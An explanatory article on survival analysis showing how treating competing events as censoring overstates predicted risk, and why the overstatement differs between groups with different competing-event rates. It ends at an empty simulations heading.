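# How treating competing events as censored distorts risk predictions differently across demographic groups

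## What is a competing event, and how does it differ from censoring?

Survival analysis, or time-to-event analysis, is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a death, a relapse or a machine failure. Doctors use it to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack within ten years, and banks use it to estimate a borrower's chance of default. In all these uses, the records stop before everyone has had the event. Statisticians have good methods for people whose records stop while they could still have the event, which is called censoring. Many models also apply these methods to people who can no longer have the event because something else, called a competing event, happened to them first. This makes the predicted risks too high, and by more for some groups than for others.

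### Three ways for a record to end

Suppose doctors follow a 70-year-old woman for ten years to see whether she has a heart attack, and an employer wants to know whether an engineer will resign within two years. If she has a heart attack in year six, or he resigns in month fourteen, the analyst knows that the event happened and when.

Suppose instead that she moves abroad in year six, and that the company collects its data in month fourteen, while the engineer is still employed. Observation has stopped, but nothing about her heart or his job has changed. She may have a heart attack the following spring, and the study won't record it. Censoring means that observation ends while a person could still have the event of interest, which is the event whose risk the model is supposed to predict.

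She might instead die of lung cancer in year six, and he might be laid off in month fourteen. The file again contains no heart attack and no resignation, but neither can happen now. An event that makes the event of interest impossible is a competing event (many authors say "competing risk"). Some definitions are wider. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, count preventive removal of the ovaries as a competing event for ovarian cancer because it greatly lowers the chance of the disease.

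The distinction between a competing event and censoring is easy to lose in a data file. Satagopan and colleagues analysed a registry of 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder, to estimate how many develop a blood cancer. Patient 746 was alive and free of blood cancer at last contact, 509 months after birth. Patient 747 died at 522 months, also without blood cancer. The standard analysis codes both patients as censored.

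Competing events occur wherever people use survival models. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, give examples from cancer care, hiring, lending and marketing. The table below lists these beside typical cases of censoring. Its hospital row comes from *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, a 2025 study of bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that run into a large vein).

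| Setting | Event of interest | Competing events | Typical censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer care | Recurrence of the cancer | Death from another cause | Study closes with the patient alive and free of recurrence |
| Hospital care | Bloodstream infection | Discharge, death | Patient still on the ward at the data cut-off |
| Employment | Resignation | Layoff, disability, retirement | Employee still in the job at the cut-off |
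| Lending | Default | Repayment on schedule or early, death | Loan still running at the cut-off |
| Customer retention | Cancellation of a service | Relocation, death | Customer still subscribed at the cut-off |

A competing event can be a good outcome, such as paying off a loan, after which the borrower can no longer default on it. The same event can count as censoring in one setting and as a competing event in another, depending on whether the predicted outcome can still happen afterward. A heart patient who moves abroad is censored, because she can still have a heart attack in her new country. For a company that predicts cancellations, a customer's move abroad can be a competing event, because the customer no longer has a service to cancel.

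### What the standard method assumes

The usual tool for censored data is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a survival curve that the analyst builds up one event at a time. At each time when someone has the event, the analyst takes the people who are still under observation and event-free, works out what share of them got past that moment, and multiplies this share by the shares from all earlier event times. In symbols, if nᵢ people are at risk at event time tᵢ and dᵢ of them have the event, the estimated probability of remaining event-free up to time t is

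S(t) = ∏ (nᵢ − dᵢ) / nᵢ, taking the product over all event times tᵢ ≤ t.

The estimated risk is one minus S(t). In an example from Satagopan and colleagues, 100 breast cancer patients begin follow-up, five die at the end of the first year and ten more die at two years. S(t) at two years is 95/100 × 85/95 = 85%, so the estimated risk of death by then is 15%. Because nobody is censored, this equals the proportion of patients who die.

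Censoring affects the estimate through nᵢ, the number of people at risk. A censored person counts as at risk until observation stops, and the people who remain then represent them in the estimate. Late in a study, each remaining person can represent many others. By 498 months, only 11 of the 755 people in the Fanconi registry were still under observation and free of blood cancer. When one of those 11 received a diagnosis, the estimated share free of blood cancer fell from 41.2% to 37.5%.

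This is fair only if, at any time, people whose observation has just ended have the same future risk as similar people still under observation. Statisticians call this assumption independent or non-informative censoring. It holds if T, the time to the event, and C, the time at which observation would end, are independent given x, the person's characteristics. A study that closes on a date fixed in advance usually meets this condition, but a trial from which the sickest patients drop out does not. If the aim is to predict what will actually happen, the assumption fails for the woman who died of lung cancer, because her risk of a later heart attack is zero, while the living patients who stand in for her all have some risk.

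### One rate and two kinds of risk

When competing events are possible, an analyst can estimate several different quantities, and much of the confusion comes from mixing them up. Let T now be the time of a person's first event of any kind, and let D be its type, with 1 for the event of interest and 2 for the competing event.

The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which one type of event occurs among people who have had no event yet. For the engineer's employer it is, roughly, this month's resignations divided by the number of people still in their jobs at the start of the month. Formally,

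λ₁(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ, D = 1 | T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero,

and λ₂(t) is the same rate for the competing event. A hazard is a speed, and by itself it does not tell the employer what share of the staff will have resigned by the end of next year.

That share is the absolute risk: the probability of having the event of interest by a given time when competing events also occur. Statisticians call it the cumulative incidence, and write it as

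F₁(t) = P(T ≤ t, D = 1) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) λ₁(u) du,

where S(u) is now the probability of having had no event of either type by time u. The integral adds up, moment by moment, the share of people still available to have the event multiplied by the rate at which they have it. Because S(u) shrinks with both hazards, the absolute risk depends on both. If layoffs increase while the resignation rate among remaining staff stays put, fewer people will ever resign. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is the counterpart of Kaplan–Meier for this quantity, and it takes people out of S(u) when a competing event happens to them.

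Net risk is the risk of the event of interest in a hypothetical world where competing events never occur. Let T₁ be the time at which a person would have the event of interest in that world. The net risk is then P(T₁ ≤ t). Nobody can observe T₁ for a woman who dies of cancer first, so any estimate of net risk rests on an assumption about when she would have had the event. Coding competing events as censored and taking one minus the Kaplan–Meier curve gives the naive estimate, which equals the net risk only if T₁ is independent of the time to the competing event. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011) point out in *Competing risks and the clinical community* that this independence cannot be tested with data of this kind and is often unrealistic.

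Net risk is also a vague idea, as Koller and colleagues illustrate with an example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland and coauthors. How long people would live if no one died of lung cancer depends on how those deaths were prevented. If a new chemotherapy prevented them, other causes of death would be unaffected. If everyone gave up smoking, deaths from heart disease and chronic lung disease would fall too, giving a different survival curve.

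Some questions call for net risk, but a patient deciding about a drug normally wants to know what will actually happen to her, and the naive estimate of that risk is too high. Among 156,245 Danish patients with a blood clot in a vein, the ten-year risk of a major cardiovascular event was 30.7% by the naive estimate and 23.5% by the Aalen–Johansen estimate (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026, *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*).

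### How common the practice has been

Koller and colleagues made the best-known count of how often papers mishandle competing events. They took the 50 most recent eligible papers, up to October 2010, from six leading general medical journals. All 50 studied populations in which competing events were likely, such as elderly patients or patients with several illnesses. In 37 of the 50, at least one outcome had a competing event. They found a problem with how 35 papers handled competing events, and 24 of those 35 presented naive Kaplan–Meier estimates. Ten of the 50 applied a method designed for competing events, but five of those ten also presented naive curves. Only two papers used the cumulative incidence in place of the naive estimate.

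In this review, 74% of papers had competing events, and 70% (35 of 50) had a problem in handling them. Jeanselme and colleagues mistakenly give 70% as the share with competing events. Koller and colleagues chose their papers from fields where the problem was likely to arise, so neither number describes medical research in general.

Carl van Walraven and Finlay McAlister published a review of 100 papers in 2016. Jeanselme and colleagues report that nearly half of the papers used Kaplan–Meier where competing events were present, and that a third of those overstated the risk by more than 10%.

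More recent counts cover narrower topics, and they do not suggest that the habit has died out. *The importance of considering competing risks in recurrence analysis of intracranial meningioma*, published in 2024, surveyed papers since 2020 on the recurrence of a common type of brain tumour. Of the 169 papers that stated a method, 159 (94%) used Kaplan–Meier and ten used Aalen–Johansen. Kaplan–Meier is sound when a study counts death as an event alongside recurrence, so at most 94% of the estimates were naive. *Risk prediction models for hepatic encephalopathy post-transjugular intrahepatic portosystemic shunt* is a systematic review of models that predict a brain complication after a liver procedure, and 25 of its 27 studies did not account for competing events.

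Machine learning has mostly kept the single-event set-up. *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wiegrebe, Kopper and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 61 deep-learning methods from the literature up to the end of 2022 and found nine designed for competing events. None of the nine was among the 26 methods built on the Cox model, the standard regression model for survival data. Data on how people use these methods in practice are harder to find. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues, 2025) covered 196 studies, but does not list the treatment of competing events among the data it extracted. Three quarters of those studies looked at overall survival, where every death counts as the event and nothing competes with it. The treatment of competing events matters for the 81 studies with other outcomes, though some of those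 outcomes also count death as an event.

In *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, Axelsson, Litsne and colleagues (2026) trained a tool called FRACTURE-ML on the health records of 3.5 million Swedes aged 50 and over. Their main models censor people at death, but they also built a version that does not. During follow-up there were 142,327 hip fractures and 754,051 deaths. Some of those who died had probably broken a hip first, but death was clearly more common. The main models' raw predictions consistently overestimated risk, and the team recalibrated them. Censoring at death may have contributed to the error, but so may the subsampling the team used because fractures are rare, and the team does not attribute the error to either.

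### Why it persists

Competing events get treated as censoring partly because of how the data are formatted. Standard survival software takes a follow-up time for each person and an indicator equal to 1 for the event and 0 for censoring, which leaves no value for a competing event. A woman who died of a competing cause, such as cancer, and a woman who moved abroad both get a 0, without anyone having decided that their cases are alike.

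The Cox model reinforces this. It multiplies a baseline hazard, common to everybody, by a factor that depends on the person's characteristics:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(g(x)).

Sørensen and colleagues note that the ordinary version assumes a single type of outcome. DeepSurv, the neural-network method behind FRACTURE-ML, replaces Cox's weighted sum for g(x) with a network and keeps the rest of the structure, including the 0/1 indicator.

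Treating competing events as censored also persists because it is correct for estimating the cause-specific hazard. That hazard concerns only people who have had no event yet, so an analyst estimating it can censor people at their competing event, and Koller and colleagues recommend ordinary Cox software for this. The mistake comes when the analyst converts the fitted hazard into a risk with the single-event formula 1 − exp(−∫λ₁), which omits the competing event's hazard, λ₂. This mistake is easy to miss because the software reports no error and the result still lies between 0 and 1.

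Analysts sometimes cannot distinguish competing events from censoring because their data don't record why follow-up ended. Sørensen and colleagues could separate cardiovascular deaths from other deaths because Denmark keeps a national register of causes of death. But a clinic that knows only that a patient stopped coming cannot tell whether the patient died or moved, and a lender's records may show that an account closed but not why. Published papers can also omit this information even when the researchers had it. In Koller and colleagues' review, 18 papers either did not report competing deaths or counted them without analyzing them.

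Lack of software is a weaker excuse, since suitable methods and programs exist, as *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, a 2021 paper on COVID-19 studies, notes. It adds that authors often do not explain how they dealt with censoring. Monterrubio-Gómez, Constantine-Cooke and Vallejos (2022), in *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis*, also found that applied researchers had not widely adopted modern methods, and supplied worked code. The 2024 general guide *Developing clinical prediction models* recommends a competing-risks model, especially where competing events are common.

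Of the 196 cancer studies in O'Donnell and colleagues' review, 163 reported the C-index, which measures discrimination, or how well a model ranks people who have the event earlier above those who have it later or never. Only 49 assessed calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the share of people who have the event. A model can rank people nearly correctly while overestimating everyone's risk. In the Swedish hip fracture study, the 35-variable model that censored at death had the same discrimination scores at one, two and five years, to two decimal places, as the version that did not.

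## Why does censoring competing events overstate risk?

Ten people are enough to show why coding competing events as censored makes a predicted risk too high.

### A ten-person example

Suppose a clinic follows ten patients for four years to see who has a heart attack. Death from another cause is the competing event. Two patients die in year 1, two have a heart attack in year 2, three die in year 3 and one has a heart attack in year 4. The other two reach the end of year 4 with neither event. The table shows percentages at the end of each year.

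| Year | Patients at risk | Heart attacks | Deaths from other causes | Naive estimate | Share free of both events | Absolute risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate changes only when someone has a heart attack. In year 2, six of the eight patients at risk avoid one, and in year 4, two of the three at risk do. The estimated share free of a heart attack is 6/8 × 2/3 = 50%, so the naive estimate of the four-year risk is also 50%.

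The Aalen–Johansen estimate multiplies the fraction of patients at risk who have a heart attack by the share of the original group still free of both events. At the start of year 2 that share is 80%, and two of the eight patients at risk have a heart attack, which adds 80% × 2/8 = 20 percentage points. At the start of year 4 the share is 30%, and one of the three patients at risk has a heart attack, which adds 10 points. The absolute risk is therefore 30%, which equals the proportion of patients who had a heart attack (three of ten) because nobody dropped out early.

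The other 20 points come from transferring the weight of patients who die to those who survive. Each patient starts with a weight of one. When two die in year 1, Kaplan–Meier divides their weight among the eight survivors, who now have a weight of 1.25 each, so the two heart attacks in year 2 count as 2.5. After three more deaths in year 3, the three patients left have a weight of 2.5 each, so the single heart attack in year 4 also counts as 2.5. That makes five heart attacks in ten people, two more than happened. In effect, the method adds one heart attack for the two patients who died in year 1 and one for the three who died in year 3. If those five had moved abroad instead, this would be a reasonable guess at what happened to them, and 50% would be the better estimate.

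Kaplan–Meier overstates risk because, unlike the other method, it shifts the weight of people who have had a competing event onto those still at risk. Jeanselme and colleagues attribute the overstatement to people staying in the risk set after a competing event. That isn't quite right, because both methods divide by the same number of people at risk (eight in year 2 and three in year 4).

Censoring the heart attacks in the same data gives a naive 60% risk of death from other causes. Adding the naive 50% risk of heart attack brings the total to 110%, even though two patients had neither event. The same problem occurs in real studies. *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* compares estimates of the five-year risk for three ways patients leave this treatment: death, transfer to haemodialysis and a kidney transplant. The naive estimates were 50%, 59% and 39%, a total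 of 148%. The competing-risks estimates were 30%, 32% and 26%, which leaves 12% of patients alive and still on the treatment.

When follow-up is complete, counting the events shows which estimate is right. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, followed 16,237 patients hospitalized with heart failure in Ontario for five years or until death. The naive risk of cardiovascular death, which censors deaths from other causes, was 43.0%, while the absolute risk, which accounts for them as competing events, was 36.8%. In total, 5,970 patients died of cardiovascular causes, which is 36.8% of the cohort.

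### Why the naive estimate is never lower

The general argument needs only the two cause-specific hazards, λ₁ and λ₂. Write Λ₁(t) and Λ₂(t) for their totals up to time t, so that Λ₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ₁(u) du. In large samples the naive estimate approaches

N(t) = 1 − exp(−Λ₁(t)) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−Λ₁(u)) λ₁(u) du,

where the second form follows from differentiating the first. The absolute risk, as before, is

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) λ₁(u) du, with S(u) = exp(−Λ₁(u) − Λ₂(u)).

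Both integrals contain the same hazard, λ₁(u), and differ only in what multiplies it. For the absolute risk, this is the probability of having had no event of any kind. The naive estimate uses exp(−Λ₁(u)), which leaves out the competing event. Because Λ₂(u) is never negative, S(u) is never larger than exp(−Λ₁(u)), and so F₁(t) is never larger than N(t). Subtracting one from the other gives the size of the error:

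N(t) − F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−Λ₁(u)) λ₁(u) [1 − exp(−Λ₂(u))] du.

The same reasoning applies to any dataset, however small. Just before the heart attack in year 4, the Kaplan–Meier curve is at 75%, while 30% of patients are free of both events. Each method multiplies its figure by 1/3, which adds 25 points to the naive estimate and 10 to the absolute risk. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj note in *Competing risks as a multi-state model* that the inequality always holds.

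This proof does not assume that the two events are independent, and an analyst can estimate both hazards whether or not the same people are prone to both events. Austin and colleagues stress that Kaplan–Meier overstates risk whether or not its independence assumption holds. Even if deaths from other causes occurred at random, the patients who died could not go on to have heart attacks.

### What the naive estimate means

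Independence matters instead for whether the naive estimate equals the net risk. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) explains that an analyst who wants the net risk has to extend the assumption of independent censoring to competing events. This means assuming that, among people with the same recorded history and no event so far, those who have the competing event now would otherwise have had the same future risk of the event of interest as those who do not.

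A risk model meets this condition if the events are independent given its covariates, but not if an unrecorded factor causes both events. Smoking, for example, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart attacks. If a heart attack model lacks data on smoking, the patients who die of lung cancer will tend to have been at high risk of a heart attack too, so the survivors will not represent them well. The condition is especially demanding when a study records health only at the start, as many trials do, because it then requires that no later change in a patient's health affects both events. Young and colleagues say this version of the condition is often implausible.

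In the ten-patient example, net risk depends on what would have happened to the five patients who died of other causes. It is 30% if none of them would have had a heart attack within the four years, and 80% if all of them would have. The naive estimate of 50% equals the net risk only if two of the five would have had one. When the events are dependent, the true net risk can be higher or lower, and the naive estimate is then neither the absolute risk nor the net risk. Andersen and colleagues say that it cannot be interpreted as a probability in the population that supplied the data. In their theorem on the overstatement, Jeanselme and colleagues equate the naive estimate with the net risk, which is correct only if the events are independent.

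In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) studied 1,406 people who had a bone marrow transplant for acute myeloid leukaemia, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. The naive curves level off after about ten years with roughly 85% of patients apparently free of relapse, which can be misread as meaning that these patients are cured. A cure model, which estimates the share of patients who will never relapse, put that share at 87% for patients over 30 and 84% for younger ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the competing-risks analysis showed that the older patients had a much higher rate of death in remission.

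### Why the data cannot settle the matter

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that nobody can test whether competing events are independent using the usual data, which record only when each person's first event happened and which type it was.

Any population, whether its events are dependent or not, has cause-specific hazards λ₁ and λ₂. We can construct a second population in which the times to the two events, T₁ and T₂, are independent and have these same hazards. Someone in the second population is free of both events at time u with probability exp(−Λ₁(u) − Λ₂(u)), and someone still free of both has the event of interest at rate λ₁(u). Both quantities are the same in the first population, so the two populations have the same share of each type of event at every time. A model with independent events therefore fits any such data perfectly,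 and a good fit is no evidence that the events are independent.

Tsiatis gives an example in which the events are dependent. With one choice of its constants, the probability of still being free of the event of interest at time s and of the competing event at time t, if each could happen regardless of the other, is

P(T₁ > s, T₂ > t) = exp(−0.1s − 0.2t − 0.02st).

The last term links the two times, so people who go longer without the competing event would tend to have the event of interest sooner. Setting t to zero removes the competing event from the formula and gives the true net risk, which by time 4 is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. Data from this population would give a cause-specific hazard of 0.1 + 0.02t and a naive estimate of 1 − exp(−0.56), or 43%. The absolute risk by time 4 is 28%.

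In the matching population with independent events, the net risk really is 43%, but the data look the same. More data would therefore not help the analyst choose between 33% and 43%. The absolute risk is 28% in both populations because it depends only on the hazards.

It is easier to check whether ordinary censoring is related to risk than to check this for competing events. Andersen and colleagues point out that when a study closes on a fixed date, the analyst knows when observation would have ended even for patients who had the event earlier, and can test whether that time is related to their risk. The same test can't be done for competing events, because nobody knows when a patient who died of a heart attack would otherwise have died of cancer.

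Covariates can partly solve this problem. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which the net distributions can be recovered if the covariates act through a proportional hazards model or an accelerated failure time model, in which they shorten or lengthen the time to the event. The recovered distributions then depend on the analyst having chosen the right form of model. An analyst who wants the absolute risk does not need to recover the net distributions.

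### How the error grows with time

The bracket in the error formula, 1 − exp(−Λ₂(u)), starts at zero and never falls as competing events accumulate, so the error in percentage points never shrinks as the prediction horizon gets longer. The relative overstatement never shrinks either, because it is an average of the bracket over the times at which the naive curve rises, and a longer horizon adds later times, when the bracket is at least as large.

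If both hazards are constant and the horizon is short, the relative overstatement is roughly λ₂t/2. The half is there because events of interest occur, on average, about halfway through the period, when only half of the competing events have happened. With a competing rate of 4% a year, this rule gives 10% after five years, and the exact figure is a little over 9%. Over a very long horizon, the gap becomes much larger. If the event of interest occurs at 2% a year and the competing event at 4%, the naive estimate approaches 100%, while only a third of people ever have the event.

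Patient data follow this pattern. Satagopan and colleagues compared the two estimates for blood cancer in their Fanconi anaemia registry, where 199 of the 755 people died without developing blood cancer. They also compared the estimates for breast cancer deaths among 305 women, 25 of whom died of other causes. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) reports both estimates for implant failure after 84,843 hip replacements in Denmark, with death as the competing event.

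| Event of interest | Years | Naive estimate | Absolute risk | Relative overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cancer in Fanconi anaemia | 10 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 6% |
| | 20 | 22.6% | 17.8% | 21% |
| | 30 | 39.0% | 27.8% | 29% |
| | 40 | 47.8% | 31.8% | 33% |
| Hip implant failure | 5 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5% |
| | 10 | 8.5% | 7.2% | 15% |
| Death from breast cancer | 5 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 2% |
| | 10 | 14.2% | 13.6% | 4% |
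| | 15 | 18.6% | 17.6% | 5% |

Judging by the formula, the error is small for breast cancer because few of the women died of other causes. Satagopan and colleagues suggest instead that those deaths may have had nothing to do with the cancer, whereas Fanconi anaemia itself raises the risk of both blood cancer and death. But the formula includes only the rates of the two events and has no term for how closely they are related. An unrelated competing event would cause just as large an error if it were as common as death was in the Fanconi registry.

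A competing event inflates the estimate only if events of interest follow it, so the timing of competing events matters as well as their number. Suppose the three deaths in year 3 of the ten-patient example had come in year 5 instead. The naive estimate at the end of year 5 would be 37.5% rather than 50%, with the same five deaths and three heart attacks. SurPyval's *Competing Risks Analysis*, the documentation of a software package, gives an example at the opposite extreme, with six units that can fail from cause A or cause B. The last unit still at risk fails from A. Because the naive method treats that unit as representative of all the units that have left, its estimate for A jumps to 100%, while the Aalen–Johansen estimate is 7/12, or 58%.

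When competing events are rare, the bracketed term is close to zero and the two estimates are nearly equal. The relative overstatement cannot exceed 1 − exp(−Λ₂(t)), which is the naive estimate for the competing event. If that estimate is 2%, a naive risk of 10% is too high by at most 0.2 percentage points. Austin and colleagues suggest that analysts should seriously consider the problem once more than 10% of people have a competing event.

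## Why is the overstatement larger for some groups, and does a more flexible model remove it?

How much a naive estimate overstates risk depends on how often the competing event occurs, which differs widely between old and young people and between sick and healthy people. A model can estimate the hazard of a heart attack correctly in two groups and still overstate the risk more than four times as much in one as in the other.

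### Two groups with the same hazard

Suppose heart attacks occur at a constant rate of 0.02 a year in two groups of equal size. Deaths from other causes occur at 0.01 a year in the lower-mortality group and at 0.05 a year in the higher-mortality group. When both hazards are constant, the integrals for the naive estimate and the absolute risk reduce to

N(t) = 1 − exp(−λ₁t)

F₁(t) = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) × [1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)].

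The formula for the naive estimate does not contain λ₂, so both groups get the same figure. Over ten years the results are:

| Group | Heart attack hazard | Competing hazard | Naive estimate | Absolute risk | Error in points | Relative overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mortality | 0.02 | 0.01 | 18.1% | 17.3% | 0.8 | 4.7% |
| Higher mortality | 0.02 | 0.05 | 18.1% | 14.4% | 3.7 | 20.7% |

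The naive model predicts 181 heart attacks per 1,000 people over ten years in each group. About 173 happen in the lower-mortality group, where 9% of people die of another cause in that time, and about 144 in the higher-mortality group, where 36% do. The gap grows with the horizon. At five years, the model overstates risk by 2.4% in relative terms in the lower-mortality group and 11.3% in the higher-mortality group. At twenty years, it overstates risk by 8.8% and 34.7%.

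The model estimates the heart attack hazard correctly in both groups, so an audit of that hazard would find no error. Adding group membership as a predictor would not help either, because the hazard is the same in both groups and the label would not change the model's estimates.

The error can also rank people in the wrong order. For someone in the higher-mortality group whose heart attack hazard is slightly above average, at 0.022 a year, the naive model predicts a ten-year risk of 19.7%, higher than the 18.1% it predicts for members of the lower-mortality group. This person's true absolute risk is 15.7%, lower than the 17.3% for members of the lower-mortality group.

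Death rates rise steeply with age, so the overstatement is larger for older people. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a formula doctors use to predict kidney failure, treats death as censoring, and *The Effect of Age on Performance of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* found that the resulting overestimate increases with age.

### A formula for the relative overstatement

Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett, whose 2025 paper is the main theoretical treatment of this group difference, give the relative overstatement a simple meaning. According to their Theorem 1, it equals the probability that a competing event comes first, among people whose event of interest would have occurred by the horizon. With T₁ and T₂ again standing for the times of the two events if neither could prevent the other, this means that, for people with given characteristics x,

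[N(t) − F₁(t)] / N(t) = P(T₂ < T₁ | T₁ ≤ t).

The proof takes three steps.

1. Set the naive estimate equal to the net risk, P(T₁ ≤ t).
2. Write the absolute risk in the same terms. A person has the event of interest by time t exactly when T₁ ≤ t and T₁ comes before T₂, so F₁(t) = P(T₁ ≤ t, T₁ < T₂).
3. Subtract. What remains is P(T₁ ≤ t, T₂ < T₁), the probability that the event of interest would have happened by time t but the competing event came first. Dividing by P(T₁ ≤ t) gives the conditional probability in the theorem.

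In the higher-mortality group, 181 of every 1,000 people would have a heart attack within ten years if nobody died of anything else. About 37 of those 181 die of something else first, which is the 20.7% in the table. The same calculation gives a relative overstatement of 40% in the ten-patient clinic, where Kaplan–Meier in effect counted five heart attacks, two of them in patients who had already died.

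The first step of the proof is valid only if T₁ and T₂ are independent given the characteristics in the model. In Tsiatis's example of dependent events, the relative overstatement at four years is 34%, but only 14% of people whose event of interest would have occurred by then have the competing event first, so the two sides of the theorem are not equal.

One could replace independence with another assumption, such as a particular form of dependence between the two times. But *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) points out that any restriction strong enough to give more informative results is also untestable.

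Fortunately, the size of the error does not depend on any of this. Dividing the error formula from the previous section by N(t) gives

[N(t) − F₁(t)] / N(t) = ∫₀ᵗ w(u) [1 − exp(−Λ₂(u))] du, with w(u) = exp(−Λ₁(u)) λ₁(u) / N(t).

The weights w(u) add up to one. The right-hand side depends only on the two hazards, and it equals the theorem's probability in the matching population with independent events. An analyst can therefore use the theorem to calculate the size of the error even if the events are not independent. Independence is needed only to interpret that number as a share of real people.

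### From individuals to groups

To compare groups, Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett average the relative overstatement over the members of a group and subtract the average for everybody else. If R(t, x) is the relative overstatement for a person with characteristics x, the gap for group g is

Δ(t) = E[R(t, x) | g] − E[R(t, x) | not g].

In the two-group example, the gap is 20.7% − 4.7%, or 16 percentage points. Their Lemma 1 extends the theorem to this gap. The overstatement is larger in the group where the competing event more often comes first among people who would have had the event of interest by the horizon.

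This is certainly true when the groups have the same hazard for the event of interest. The weights w(u) are then identical, and a group that has accumulated more competing hazard at every time has a larger bracket at every time, so its average is also larger.

Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett also describe the result more loosely, as harm to the group with the higher rate of competing events. This version can be wrong when the groups also differ in their rate of the event of interest. Suppose one group has heart attacks at a rate of 0.20 a year and competing deaths at 0.05, while another has rates of 0.02 and 0.04. The first group has the higher rate of competing deaths, but its ten-year overstatement is 15.1%, compared with 17.0% in the second, because most of the first group's heart attacks happen early, before many people have died of something else.

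The lemma also needs care because the average of members' relative overstatements can differ from the relative overstatement for the group as a whole. Suppose a group has two equal halves. In one half, the net risk is 0.1 and the relative overstatement is 0.5. In the other, the net risk is 0.5 and the relative overstatement is 0.1. The average relative overstatement across members is therefore 0.30. The absolute risks in the two halves are 0.05 and 0.45, so the group's mean net risk is 0.30 and its mean absolute risk is 0.25. The relative overstatement for the whole group is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17.

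The two answers differ because the theorem covers only people whose event of interest would have occurred, and five times as many of them come from the high-risk half as from the low-risk half. The average over members weights both halves equally. The choice of measure can change which group looks worse off. If everybody in another group has an overstatement of 0.20, the mixed group has the larger error by the average over members (0.30 against 0.20) but the smaller one by the group-level figure (0.17 against 0.20).

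A single Kaplan–Meier curve for the mixed group would produce another result. If the hazards are constant over ten years, the competing hazard must be about 0.16 a year in the low-risk half and 0.02 in the high-risk half. The curve then gives a risk of 37% for the group, an overstatement of 0.32. Deaths remove people from the low-risk half faster, so those still under observation are increasingly the ones prone to heart attacks. The two events are therefore dependent in the group as a whole, even if they are independent within each half.

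An audit that compares the total number of events predicted with the total that occur measures the group-level figure of 0.17. The average of 0.30 better describes what a typical member experiences, and Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett use it in their simulations.

### Relative and absolute error

A larger relative overstatement does not always mean a larger error in percentage points. These two groups, again over ten years, come out in opposite orders:

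| Heart attack hazard | Competing hazard | Naive estimate | Absolute risk | Error in points | Relative overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 33.0% | 30.1% | 2.9 | 8.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 1.6 | 17.3% |

Over short horizons, the relative overstatement is roughly λ₂t/2, which depends only on the competing hazard. The absolute overstatement is about λ₁λ₂t²/2, which depends equally on both hazards. A group with few heart attacks and many other deaths can therefore have a large relative overstatement but a small absolute one. Older people tend to have high rates of both events, so both overstatements are usually larger for them.

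Any claim about fairness depends on how the error is measured. The group in the second row fares worse on the gap that Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett define. The group in the first row fares worse if a health service counts surplus predicted heart attacks, because the model predicts 29 too many per 1,000 people in that group, compared with 16 in the second. A doctor who compares each patient's risk with a fixed decision threshold also needs the error in percentage points.

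### Why flexibility does not help

A natural hope is that a neural network, which can fit far more complicated patterns than a Cox model, would learn its way around the problem. The training objective prevents this. A single-event model looks for the hazard that makes the data most likely, which means maximizing

Σ log λ(tᵢ | xᵢ), over people who had the event of interest, minus Σ Λ(tᵢ | xᵢ), over everybody,

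where tᵢ is the time at which person i's record ends, and Λ is the total of the hazard λ up to then. A competing event and a move abroad at the same time add exactly the same term, so no network can recover the difference.

With enough data and flexibility, the model that maximizes this expression finds the true cause-specific hazard, but the risk it predicts from that hazard is the naive estimate, which is too high. Improving the fit therefore doesn't remove the overstatement and brings the prediction closer to the naive estimate. A rigid model also has errors of its own, which may happen to offset the overstatement in a particular group or add to it.

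The design of one network makes the difference easy to see. Jeanselme, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Fine-Gray*, split the absolute risk of an event of type r into two factors:

Fᵣ(t | x) = P(D = r | x) × P(T ≤ t | D = r, x).

One part of the NeuralFG network estimates the share of people whose first event will be of each type, and forces the shares to add up to one. Other parts estimate how soon each type of event happens, and can only produce risks that rise with time. If an analyst codes competing events as censored, only one type is left and its share has to be one. Over a long enough period, the network will then predict that everyone will have a heart attack, however many layers it has. If both types are coded as events, it can learn that only two in seven members of the higher-mortality group will ever have a heart attack.

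### What happened in simulations

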